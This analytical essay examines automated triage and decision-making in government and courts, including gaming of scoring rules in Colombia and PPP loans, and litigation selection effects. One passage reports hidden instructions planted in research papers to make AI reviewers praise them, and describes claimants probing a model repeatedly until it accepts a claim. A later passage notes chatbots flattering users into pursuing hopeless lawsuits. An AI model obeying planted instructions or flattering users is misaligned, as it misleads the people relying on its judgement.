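Supporters of automated triage can reasonably reply that people made all these errors. The errors are hard to count. In 2013 an inspector told a parliamentary committee that about a third of people in a quick sample had left the fast track soon after entering it. The committee took this to mean that officials had wrongly allocated a third of cases, but Ouseley rejected that interpretation. Home Office figures for April to September 2013 showed that 21.5 per cent left at some stage, including 10 per cent before a decision.

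These figures don't measure how often cases were sorted wrongly. Some people left because their circumstances changed, and the figures omit people whose complex cases nobody noticed. High figures also don't prove that officials sorted carelessly. The triage system in the invented example sorts 90 per cent of cases correctly, but if half of asylum claims are complex, a tenth of the cases in its fast queue would still be complex.

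Software might well be more consistent. Harris County's magistrates often disagreed about similar bail cases, while a single triage model would treat identical files alike. But consistency would not reveal facts that applicants withheld at the screening interview. Software using the same questionnaire would also have missed the torture, and it would have missed every such case in the same way.

A person who both sorts and decides cases has an advantage over a filter applied at intake, because she can reclassify a case as she reads it. If she finds a psychiatrist's letter in a routine-looking file, she can stop treating the case as routine. Designers can let a machine do the same by allowing it to hand over a case after it has read the whole file, but they would need to test whether it does so. Pochampally's models asked for permission less often when acting than when judging, so a model that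 recognises complex cases in a test may still decide them itself in real use.

### Letting a machine approve but not refuse

Canada has reduced the harm from bad sorting in another way, by automating only favourable findings. Since 2018 its immigration department has used software to sort visitor visa applications, starting with online applications from China and India. If the software classes an application as routine, it can approve the applicant's eligibility, which includes having enough money and being likely to go home. It can't refuse anyone. Officers assess eligibility in all other cases, and they check every applicant for security and criminal risks before making the final decision.

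The routing condition shows why it can be sensible to let the machine approve cases but not refuse them. Suppose a wrong approval does $200 of harm, a wrong refusal does $5,000, and an officer who makes no mistakes costs $40 a case. The machine should approve when the chance that the applicant is ineligible is below 40 ÷ 200, or 20 per cent. It should refuse only when the chance that she is eligible is below 40 ÷ 5,000, or 0.8 per cent. Few files will justify that much certainty, so the agency loses little by forbidding the machine to refuse. The result could reverse where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, as may be true of a pilot's licence.

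When the software treats a complex visa application as simple, the applicant gets a favourable finding that she perhaps should not have had. Most of the harm falls on the government, which chose the system. But an applicant who benefits from a mistake has no reason to report it, so complaints and appeals will not reveal these errors. The sorting can also harm other applicants. Those the software does not approve may wait longer, and an officer who knows that it did not approve them might start out suspicious. If the software approves one nationality less often than another, the sorting can put people of that nationality at a disadvantage even though a human made every refusal.

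The approach also works only for decisions with one private party. It can't work for evictions, because any decision that favours the tenant goes against the landlord. Benefits fall in between, because a mistaken approval can hurt the claimant if the agency later asks for the money back. Agencies in Australia and Michigan demanded repayment even from people who had been paid correctly. To make automated approvals safe for claimants, an agency would have to promise that anyone who answered its questions honestly can keep the money.

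## How people adapt their claims to automated criteria

Canada's visa software approves applications that look routine, which gives applicants a reason to make theirs look routine. Any agency that sorts or decides cases by fixed criteria creates the same incentive. In purely financial terms, changing a claim pays when

(increase in the chance of success) × (value of success) > cost of the change + (chance of being caught × penalty)

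Suppose an agency pays a benefit worth $3,000 to people who work fewer than 20 hours a week. A woman who works 25 hours could type "19" on the form at no cost and be sure to qualify. If the agency catches 2 per cent of such lies and the penalty, including repayment, is $20,000, the expected penalty is only $400. If it checks employers' records and catches 20 per cent, the expected penalty is $4,000, which is more than the benefit is worth. Many people would tell the truth either way, but an agency with 10,000 claimants can't count on all of them to do so.

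When a program always applies the same test, a claimant who knows the test can be almost certain that a change to their claim will work. A web form may also catch fewer lies than an interview, and once one person has found an answer that works, others can copy it.

### An attic full of unread books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people adapt to automated criteria as a game. Its opening example is a school that uses software to predict which applicants will do well. Children whose parents own many books tend to succeed at school, so the software might count books. But parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

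In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, a procedure for accepting or rejecting people. A player called Contestant sees it and may alter his details, but each change lowers his score by some amount. Acceptance adds 1 to his score and rejection subtracts 1, so he picks the change with the smallest deduction among those that would get him accepted, and makes it if the deduction is less than 2. Jury's score is the share of people who get the result their original details deserved.

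Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books deserve a place at a school, a place is worth $400 to every family, and books cost $5 each. A family will buy up to 79 books to get in, because 80 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, every family with at least 21 books gets in. If it publishes a threshold of 179, a family with 100 books buys 79 more, but a family with 99 would need 80 and buys none. The school then admits exactly the children who deserve a place, but the family with 100 books has spent $395 on books it didn't want, and Jury's score doesn't include that expense.

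The higher threshold works only because every family faces the same costs and values a place equally. Otherwise, a family that would pay $800 for a place could get in with 20 books of its own, while a family with 100 books and no spare cash would stay out. Hardt and colleagues' efficient method also requires costs to be what they call separable, a condition that the price of books satisfies. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement". Hardt and colleagues proved that without it, even getting close to the best classifier can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it is hard even to find a local optimum, roughly a classifier that no small change would improve.

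These results cover the worst case, and an agency may do reasonably well with rough estimates. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their messages and only a little gaming took place. It helped that some details are hard to change. For example, deleting a malware link from a spam message defeats the message's purpose.

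### Improving, explaining and lying

The model evaluates each decision against the person's original details, so every change counts as a distortion. If a child reads the new books and becomes a better student, her admission still counts as a mistake. The law has to distinguish real improvements like hers from distortions.

A landlord who repairs a boiler to get a letting licence has done what the licensing law was meant to achieve. When the garden-centre worker learns to explain the cut in her hours instead of just ticking "quit", her situation stays the same, but a correct decision becomes more likely. A man who works 25 hours and reports 19 makes a correct decision less likely.

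The unread books are harder to classify. The parents can truthfully say they own them, but the purchase has done nothing for the child. Similarly, a woman who cuts her hours from 21 to 19 to keep a benefit hasn't lied. Whether the agency should object depends on whether the benefit is meant for people who can't find more work or for anyone who works part-time.

If an agency publishes a 20-hour limit and 1,000 more people then report 19 hours, it can't tell why from the claims alone. Some may have cut their shifts, some may have stopped counting unpaid breaks, and some may be lying. To tell these groups apart, the agency needs evidence from people who had no reason to adapt their claims, or records that claimants did not supply.

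### Colombia's score of 47

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed families about topics such as housing, utilities, schooling and income. A program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified if they scored 47 or less.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million urban residents whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, there was no clear break in the number of people at a score of 47. From 1998, the number fell abruptly just above that score, and the drop grew over the following years.

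The economists tested explanations other than manipulation. They simulated the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula did not produce a break at 47. No break appeared when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 either, which counts against Colombia's 1999 recession as the cause. If municipalities had become better at finding poor neighbourhoods, scores would have fallen generally, without a break at the cut-off. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods also stayed fairly steady, apart from surges before elections.

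Much of the manipulation seems to have happened in municipal offices. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so those scores had not simply been replaced with lower ones. But about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 per cent of them fell below the cut-off, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They all scored 31 despite coming from different neighbourhoods, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled every interview.

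Local politicians had a motive to help people qualify for health insurance, because those people might then vote for them. In the early years many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before elections. Once people realised that they needed a low score, and officials knew how to produce one, changing the answers became more useful. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested. This association was modest, and it appeared in the six months before an election but not in the comparison periods.

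Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. They don't rule out that families themselves lied, and mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. Some of the three million may have been poor in ways the formula missed, and for them a false answer could have served the programme's purpose.

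The simple game has one Contestant, who alters his own details. In Colombia, the people who altered claimants' details were often officials with access to the data, so warning claimants not to lie would have done little to prevent it. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula. These changes probably made mass manipulation harder, but Camacho and Conover cite a study by Martha Bottia and colleagues that found individuals manipulating the second system too.

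### Pandemic loans from online lenders

Americans had a similar opportunity during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) provided $793 billion in forgivable loans to small businesses through private lenders. Online lenders ("fintechs"), which relied on apps and automated screening, made less than 5 per cent of the loans in the first round, in April 2020. By May 2021 they were making more than 80 per cent.

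Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared the loan records with other data, looking mainly for four warning signs: a company missing from business registers, several loans to one home address, implausibly high pay for the industry and area, and a job count that differed widely from the one the borrower had given another relief programme. At least one sign appeared in 12 per cent of all loans and 23 per cent of those from online lenders, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. Griffin (2022), in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, told a congressional subcommittee that 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion were suspicious, but stressed that no single sign proved fraud.

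Some of the patterns suggest that borrowers adapted their claims to a formula. The PPP counted at most $100,000 of annual pay per person, which let a one-person business borrow up to about $20,833. In a 2021 draft of the paper, each of the four signs became more common at that ceiling, especially among online lenders. Borrowers at the ceiling were more likely to share a home address with other borrowers, which can't be explained by honest high earners borrowing the maximum. The other relief programme offered $1,000 per employee for up to ten employees. Griffin testified that many borrowers had reported ten employees to that programme and only themselves to the PPP. He also described 938 loans of $20,000 each for "miscellaneous crop farming" in downtown Chicago.

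Fraud also seems to have spread as people learned what worked. Suspicious lending by online lenders in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme, even though the need for speed had probably eased. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, compared postcode areas with the same rate of suspicious loans in the first round. The rate then grew much faster in areas with strong Facebook ties to other places with many suspicious loans. They also matched more than 17,600 members of social media groups about pandemic relief to loan records. Members of groups that used words such as "sauce" and "method", slang for instructions on getting money, had more suspicious loans than those in more innocent groups.

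Socially connected areas had similar rates of fraud even when the team controlled for income, education and other characteristics, and when it looked only at ties to areas more than 500 miles away. This makes it less likely that the rates were similar only because friends resemble each other. Connected areas also tended to use the same online lenders and to have clusters of loans with identical details, which is easier to explain if people were sharing instructions.

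### Whether automation caused the fraud

Online lenders had different customers, so the difference between lenders doesn't show that automation caused the fraud. Dominitz (2022) argued in *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud* that tiny businesses run from home were more likely to show the warning signs, whether or not they were honest. At two lenders that worked with Blueacorn, a company that helped people apply, 99.8 per cent of borrowers reported a single job, compared with about 35 per cent at traditional lenders, and over 90 per cent gave a home address, compared with 42 per cent. He also pointed out that nobody knew how many suspicious loans were fraudulent or how many fraudulent loans had no warning signs.

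Blueacorn paid for that critique, and Griffin runs a firm that investigates financial fraud, so both sides had an interest in the answer. Griffin testified that online lenders had more suspicious loans among every type of borrower, even after he and his co-authors controlled for many characteristics of the loans and borrowers. This weakens Dominitz's explanation but doesn't establish the true rate of fraud.

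Lenders also had little reason to check, because they earned fees for making loans and the government bore the loss if a loan went bad. Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?* puts much of the blame on that guarantee and on weak government oversight. The online lenders Square and Intuit had among the lowest rates of suspicious loans. Both already had many customers and a reputation to protect, and Griffin concluded that online lending in itself "does not appear to be the problem".

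Automation also helped honest borrowers. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated online lenders. When traditional banks automated their processing, they also lent more to Black-owned businesses. Differences in fraud rates could not fully explain these findings. An agency that responded to the fraud by relying again on personal relationships with bank managers might therefore shut out honest people who had none.

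The better explanation is probably that checks were weak and borrowers could choose their lender. There were 4,902 lenders in the 2021 draft's count, and someone with false papers needed only one that didn't look closely. Borrowers could adapt by choosing who would judge their application as well as by changing its contents. Tighter checks seem to have helped. Griffin and colleagues cite research which found that requiring extra documentation for loans above $150,000 in 2021 reduced fraud without unduly burdening borrowers.

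### Why lawyers reach for standards

Tax lawyers have long dealt with this kind of adaptation. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999) that it undermines the usual case for writing detailed rules only for common situations. If a tax rule treats a rare transaction too generously, people will start using that transaction, and it will stop being rare.

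Suppose a law taxes the sale of a building but not the grant of a lease. Owners can then avoid the tax by granting a 999-year lease with all the rent payable on the first day, which hardly anybody would otherwise have a reason to do. The legislature can add a rule that treats leases of more than 100 years as sales, but then owners will grant leases of 99 years. Each new rule makes the law longer and gives advisers another limit to plan around.

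Weisbach's remedy was to add a standard that lets officials disregard a transaction if it follows the words of the rules but defeats their purpose. The rules can then stay fairly simple, because their drafters no longer have to anticipate every trick. The standard also deters avoidance, since an owner who can't tell whether officials will accept a 99-year lease may decide not to pay an adviser to draft one. But honest owners with unusual plans face the same uncertainty.

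Property law has often gone back and forth between rules and standards. Under early English mortgages, a borrower who missed the agreed day for repayment lost the land, whatever the excuse. A dishonest lender could exploit this clear rule by being hard to find on that day. Courts later began to give borrowers more time, depending on the circumstances, which made lenders' rights much less certain. Lenders responded with contracts meant to restore certainty. One version let the buyer pay in instalments but kept the land in the seller's name until the last payment. Californian courts enforced such contracts strictly in the 1890s, but by the 1960s they were protecting buyers who fell behind.

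Land registries have a similar history. Under the simplest rule, whoever registers a purchase first owns the land. But this let a buyer who knew the seller had already sold the land to somebody else take it by registering first. Most American states came to deny protection to buyers who knew of the earlier sale, and courts had to decide what a buyer should have known. In these examples, the rule became less clear because somebody had used it to get a result that judges or legislators found intolerable.

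Automated criteria may go through this cycle faster. An agency can change its software in weeks, whereas courts took generations to soften mortgage law. But the spread of suspicious loans over little more than a year suggests that people adapt faster too.

### A standard that anyone can test at home

If standards are hard to game because people can't be sure how they will be applied, they may be much easier to game when AI applies them. Suppose a tax authority announces that a language model will decide whether a lease is really a sale, and an adviser can use the same model. She submits a 99-year lease, then an 80-year one, then shorter ones, until the model accepts a 62-year agreement as a lease. If the model's answers are stable, the standard now works as a rule that any lease longer than 62 years is a sale. Nobody voted for this rule, and only people who have tested the model know about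 it.

An adviser can test a claim on a copy of the model hundreds of times in private. Advisers could always ask the authority for a ruling or guess what a judge would do, but asking takes time and reveals the plan to the authority. Some of the evidence on stability makes the danger that advisers will tailor claims to the model more plausible. GPT-5 was so consistent under South Dakota's flexible standard that a lawyer who had seen a few of its answers could have predicted the rest.

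An unstable model is no safer if claimants can choose their wording. Suppose a model refuses a weak claim, but each rewording has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing its answer to yes. The chance that at least one of 20 drafts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A claimant who tests 20 drafts on the model at home can submit the one that works and keep the other 19 to herself. If the model also gives different answers to the same text, that draft may fail at the agency, but an agency could hardly defend random decisions as a safeguard.

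People already write for AI readers in other fields. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding research papers with hidden instructions that told AI reviewers to praise them. In experiments from the same year, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models tended to prefer CVs they had written themselves. If that preference extends to benefit claims, an applicant could gain an advantage, without changing any facts, by writing the claim with the same model that assesses it. Neither finding shows how often benefit claimants do anything similar.

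Writing software can improve accuracy by helping claimants explain what happened when they would once have left the "exceptional circumstances" box empty. But it can also write a moving explanation for someone with no exceptional circumstances. The agency therefore can't rely as much on how well people write, and needs more evidence about whether what they write is true.

Keeping the model or its instructions secret would make testing harder. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrets leak and that outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. A firm that files thousands of claims a year could learn this far more easily than someone who files one. Secrecy would also leave people without notice of what the law requires, as Montana's old speed law did.

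Predictability does little harm when people can get a better decision only by behaving as the law is meant to encourage. Drivers who know the speed limit, for example, can avoid a fine by slowing down. Predictability does more harm when people can easily change the evidence without changing the underlying facts. How easily a norm can be gamed therefore depends at least as much on the evidence as on whether the norm is a rule or a standard. A rule of "fewer than 20 hours", checked against reliable weekly records from employers, may be harder to game than a standard of "genuinely in need", judged from a letter.

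One advantage of AI-applied standards is that a model could check whether the claims in every application make sense, while officials have time to check only a few. It might notice, for example, that a borrower claims to grow crops in downtown Chicago. But a model that reads applications one at a time could still dismiss that as a wrong industry code. To recognise the pattern, it would have to find that 937 other borrowers had made the same claim for the same amount.

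### The 10,000 cases after people adapt

The invented example of 10,000 cases assumed that the mix of cases and the quality of triage stayed the same. Suppose instead that people learn which claims the agency treats as simple. More claims contain a doubtful fact that somebody ought to examine, so the share of complex cases rises from 5 to 15 per cent. These claims also look more like simple ones, so triage catches only 70 per cent of them. The machine still gets 1 per cent of simple cases and 40 per cent of complex ones wrong. These figures are also invented, and neither the Colombian nor the American research measured anything equivalent.

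| | Before | After people adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 500 | 1,500 |
| Complex cases that triage catches | 450 | 1,050 |
| Complex cases sent to the machine | 50 | 450 |
| Simple cases sent to the machine | 8,550 | 7,650 |
| Machine's errors | about 106 | about 257 |

The machine is as accurate on each kind of case as before, but its error rate rises from 1.2 to 3.2 per cent. Three times as many cases are complex and triage misses three times as large a share of them, so nine times as many complex cases reach the machine. It would have made about 137 errors if only the share of complex cases had risen, and about 146 if only triage had got worse. Officials also handle 1,900 cases instead of 1,400. The example keeps the total at 10,000 cases, although automation may also change how many people file.

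Better evidence could undo part of the damage. Suppose the agency checks a key fact with employers in every case, and triage again catches 90 per cent of complex cases. The machine then makes 120 fewer errors. Officials receive 300 more complex cases and, if they get 15 per cent of those wrong, make 45 more errors, so the agency prevents 75 errors overall. At $1,000 of harm per error, that is worth $75,000. The extra official decisions cost $12,000 at $40 each, which leaves a gain of $63,000, so the agency should be willing to spend up to about $6 a case on the checks.

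## How automation changes which disputes arrive and how hard they are fought

An agency that receives 10,000 cases may receive more or fewer once it automates its decisions. People decide whether to file, settle or appeal partly by predicting the result and what it will cost to get it, and automation can change both.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein analysed these choices in a 1984 article, "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation". Klerman and Lee write in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that the article's lasting contribution is the insight that the cases courts decide are not a random sample of all disputes. Two people who agree on who would win can save the cost of a trial by settling, so judges mostly see people who disagree about the likely winner.

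### When it pays to settle

Suppose a customer claims $5,000 from a builder over a leaking roof. She thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and he thinks she has a 50 per cent chance. In Priest and Klein's model, they go to trial if

her estimate − his estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ amount at stake

The table uses invented figures to show what happens if AI makes trials much cheaper. Both estimates are of the customer's chance of winning. The costs are the total for both sides, and each side pays half.

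| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trial | $3,500 | $700 |
| Cost of settling | $500 | $200 |
| Saved by settling | $3,000 | $500 |
| They go to trial if their estimates differ by more than | 60 points | 10 points |
| The least she will accept | $2,500 | $3,750 |
| The most he will pay | $4,000 | $2,750 |

Before AI, any payment between $2,500 and $4,000 leaves both of them better off than a trial. AI makes a trial cheaper, so although they disagree as much as before, she now wants at least $3,750 and he will pay at most $2,750, and no payment is acceptable to both.

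AI could also reduce the disagreement. If they both ask the same reliable model about the case, her estimate might fall to 66 per cent and his rise to 62, and they would settle even though a trial is cheap. If a court let a consistent machine decide such cases, prediction would be easier still, since the parties could run the claim through a copy. But a shared forecast can't remove disagreement about facts that only one side knows. If the builder knows that he left out a waterproof layer and the customer doesn't, they will give the model different accounts and get different answers. Klerman and Lee note that most later models of litigation assume this kind of private information. In those models, people can fail to settle even when a deal would suit them both.

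Priest and Klein's model also shows why close cases are the most likely to reach court. Suppose the law draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable work, and the customer and the builder each judge the quality of his work with some error. If the customer thinks the work falls exactly on the line, she puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent. If the builder thinks it was better by one standard deviation of that error, he puts her chance at 16 per cent, a gap of 34 points. If the work was much better and they differ by the same amount, their estimates might be 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, a gap of about 2 points, which leaves them very little to fight about.

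As both sides get better at judging their cases, fewer disputes go to trial, and those that do lie closer to the line between winning and losing. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would then win about half of all trials, provided both sides had the same amount at stake. Klerman and Lee report that this prediction has only modest empirical support and that most other models don't imply it. The more basic claim, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has held up well.

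If a court buys a machine to decide its simple cases, many of those cases may stop arriving. That would benefit the people who no longer need a court, but the remaining cases would be harder on average than the ones the court tested the machine on.

### An agency with more to lose

The calculation changes when one side has more at stake than the other, as an agency with an automated system often does. Say the system denies a woman's claim for a $5,000 benefit using a method it has also applied to nine other people. If a court finds the method unlawful, the agency has to pay all ten people, a total of $50,000. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

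If the agency puts her chance of winning at 20 per cent, it expects to lose $10,000 by fighting, so it is cheaper to give her the $5,000 and keep using the same method. If it puts her chance at 2 per cent, it expects to lose only $1,000, and it will probably fight. The agency therefore concedes the cases that might expose a fault in the machine and defends those where the machine was almost certainly right. Anyone who counted only the court judgments would conclude that the machine rarely makes mistakes.

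Priest and Klein similarly predicted that plaintiffs win fewer than half of trials when defendants have more to lose, and researchers have partly confirmed this. Human officials can also concede awkward cases. But officials who each use their own judgement make different mistakes, so a ruling against one affects fewer of the others' decisions.

### Cheap filing brings in new cases

Settlement removes clear disputes, while cheaper filing adds disputes that would not otherwise have reached a court. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice facing someone with a legal problem, who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 40 per cent of the time, while representing herself takes $1,000 worth of effort and wins 20 per cent of the time. She will represent herself if the claim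 is worth between $5,000 and $20,000. Below $5,000 the effort isn't worth it, and above $20,000 she does better with a lawyer.

Now AI cuts the effort of drafting to $200. The range of claims for which she represents herself widens to $1,000 to $24,000. People with claims worth $1,000 to $5,000 now file instead of giving up, and those with claims worth $20,000 to $24,000 represent themselves instead of hiring lawyers.

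Weaker claims become worthwhile too. If filing a $10,000 claim takes $1,000 of effort, it is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least 10 per cent. If automation cuts the effort to $200, a 2 per cent chance is enough. Some people with weak claims have been badly treated but lack proof, while others have no case.

Easier settlement and cheaper filing have opposite effects on the mix of cases. In another invented example, a court receives 10,000 disputes a year, of which 1,000 are complex. Its decisions become so predictable that 80 per cent of the simple disputes and 20 per cent of the complex ones settle before they reach it. The court then receives 1,800 simple cases and 800 complex ones, and the complex share rises from 10 to 31 per cent. If cheaper filing then brings in 5,000 new cases, 500 of them complex, the complex share falls to 17 per cent, although the court now has 1,300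 complex cases instead of the original 1,000. A manager who saw only that the total had fallen from 10,000 to 7,600 would think the court's work had become easier.

### Plaintiffs without lawyers

There is good evidence that more Americans are suing without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed in federal courts between the 2008 and 2025 fiscal years, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33 per cent of cases before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and in 16.94 per cent afterwards, reaching 22.3 per cent in the last quarter. The average number of cases filed without a lawyer rose by 55 per cent, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while the number filed by lawyers fell by 3 per cent.

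The share hardly changed in the years before the release and then climbed by about three percentage points a year. There was no clear jump at the release, which fits the gradual spread of a new tool. The increase was largest in civil rights cases and in a mixed group of claims under other statutes, while self-representation became less common in social security and immigration cases.

Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from the two groups with the largest increases. The test combined three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and certain words that AI uses often. Some people write like that without AI, so the useful figure is the increase in the share of flagged complaints since ChatGPT's release. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely instead of filling in a court form,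 that share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

| Freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff had not appeared before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |

The flagged complaints look more professional but did worse. Plaintiffs' win rates at judgment did not clearly differ, but so few cases reached judgment that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The outcome figures also leave out open cases, which may include some of the stronger ones.

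Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations for the dismissals. Chatbots are better at producing legal language than at setting out the particular facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may attract weaker cases, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade people that a hopeless claim is a good one. The study can't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. People whose claims are sound but badly drafted need help setting out the facts, and people with bad claims need advice not to sue.

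Triage is harder because a complaint's polish no longer seems to be a good guide to its merit. An intake system might treat a complaint with 20 citations as complex and send it to a judge, who finds after an hour that it contains no legal claim. If developers then trained the system to recognise such complaints as weak, it might reject a good claim because a first-time plaintiff had used a chatbot to write it.

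### Why the figures don't prove that AI caused the rise

Cohen-Sasson didn't observe who used AI and describes the findings as associations. Detected AI text is also too rare to explain the whole increase in self-represented filings, even if every extra flagged complaint was a case that nobody would otherwise have filed. About 35 per cent of self-represented filings since ChatGPT's release are additional to the earlier average, while the share of complaints flagged for AI text rose by 13.9 percentage points. However, the two figures cover different sets of cases, and the test misses people who used AI for research or rewrote its text, so AI could account for much more of the increase than the test detects.

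Zhang and colleagues used prisoners as a comparison group to try to rule out other causes. A new court fee or a backlog in a district would affect both prisoners and other people, but chatbots would presumably help prisoners less, since few of them can use one. In 89 federal districts, the self-representation rate rose 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years. Adjusting for an earlier upward trend reduced the difference to 5.7 points.

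The pattern across case types also suggests that drafting matters. Self-representation rose most where plaintiffs have to write a complaint from scratch, and didn't rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers can't appear and a claim is a one-page form.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The difference rose from 1.5 points in 2024 to 6.6 in 2025, and anything else that brought people outside prison into court that year could have produced the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, acknowledge that they can't use the timing to distinguish AI from other gradual changes. A trial that gave only some people with legal problems access to a chatbot, then compared how many in each group sued, would come much closer to isolating AI's effect.

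In both studies, judges rather than automated systems decided the cases. The studies suggest that an agency may face a surge of AI-assisted claims whether or not it uses AI itself.

### Faster decisions and more appeals

In 2002 the United States tried something much like delegating simple cases to AI, except that people decided both the simple and the complex cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, including deportation orders, had an enormous backlog. The Department of Justice decided that single members would handle appeals that raised no novel questions or difficult matters of law, so that panels of three could concentrate on complex cases. It also cut the Board from 19 members to 11.

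A single member could approve the immigration judge's decision without giving reasons if the case met a test that shows how officials define a simple case. The result must be correct and any errors harmless. In addition, either precedent must squarely control the issues, with no novel set of facts, or the issues must be too insubstantial to need a written opinion. The test was still in force in early 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). Deciding that an issue is insubstantial takes judgement, so the member who sorts the case has already partly decided it.

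The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* reported that summary rulings rose from 9 per cent of the Board's decisions in February 2002 to 38 per cent in March and more than half by August. The backlog shrank from 56,000 cases in August 2002 to about 28,000 in January 2006.

But many more people went on to the federal courts. Before 2002 they had challenged about 5 per cent of the Board's decisions, or 125 a month. By early 2006 they were challenging about 30 per cent, or more than 1,000 a month, according to *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006), from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the Board. The office calculated that the courts would have received only about 200 a month at the old rate. The Board's faster work therefore explains less than a tenth of the additional cases, and people's greater willingness to appeal explains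 the rest.

Some federal courts struggled to cope with the appeals. Hethmon (2006), in *Tsunami Watch on the Coast of Bohemia*, cites press reports that immigration appeals to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rose from roughly 900 in 2001 to 6,000 in 2004. By September 2005 the Second Circuit in New York had stopped hearing oral argument in asylum appeals. Federal judges were now saving time by giving cases less attention, as the judges below them had done. The immigration lawyer Stephen Yale-Loehr compared the reform to squeezing a balloon.

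### Why people appealed

There is surprisingly weak evidence for the obvious explanation of the surge, that people don't trust a one-line refusal from a single official. Hethmon reports that a study by Yale-Loehr, John Palmer and Elizabeth Cronin found no significant difference in appeal rates between decisions by one member and by three, or between decisions with and without an opinion. By the 2005 fiscal year, fewer than 20 per cent of the Board's decisions lacked an opinion, yet appeals were still rising.

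Hethmon had worked for a group that campaigned for the reform, so he had reason to welcome this finding. The finding also doesn't rule out that the reform damaged trust in the Board as a whole. If immigrants and their lawyers thought the Board was rushing, they might have challenged its careful decisions as readily as its hasty ones.

Other things changed at the same time. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Board rejected 86 per cent of appeals in October 2002, up from 59 per cent a year earlier, and only people who lose have a reason to go to court. The share of the Board's decisions that involved people in detention also fell, from between 19 and 38 per cent to between 12 and 14 per cent. Detainees are less likely to go to court because doing so can prolong their detention.

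A rough calculation suggests that these two changes don't fully explain the rise in the appeal rate. The higher rejection rate would raise it from 5 to about 7 per cent. Even if detained people never appealed, and their share fell by the largest amount those ranges allow, the appeal rate would reach only about 10 per cent, so something else must have tripled it.

The government suspected that people were appealing to delay deportation. Palmer and his co-authors agreed that delay could be an incentive, but pointed out that appeals could have brought similar delays before 2002. They also noted that the number of immigration lawyers had grown, and suggested that so many clients lost at once that lawyers in some communities began taking cases to the federal courts routinely. That seems plausible, and it would help explain why appeals kept rising after every federal circuit had upheld the reform,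 since lawyers who have learned to bring one type of appeal can bring the next with less work.

The courts upheld more than 90 per cent of the Board's decisions, and the government said this rate had not changed much. This counts against the idea that the reform made the Board much less accurate, though courts defer to agencies on questions of fact and so miss some mistakes. It also means that the extra appeals led courts to correct more decisions. If courts reversed or sent back 8 per cent of decisions in both periods, they corrected about 10 a month before the reform and at least 80 afterwards.

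An agency that hopes to save money by streamlining should count the cost of these appeals. Suppose a reform saves $100 on each of 4,000 decisions a month, or $400,000, and leads to 800 more appeals a month. If an appeal costs the courts and the government more than $500, the public loses money.

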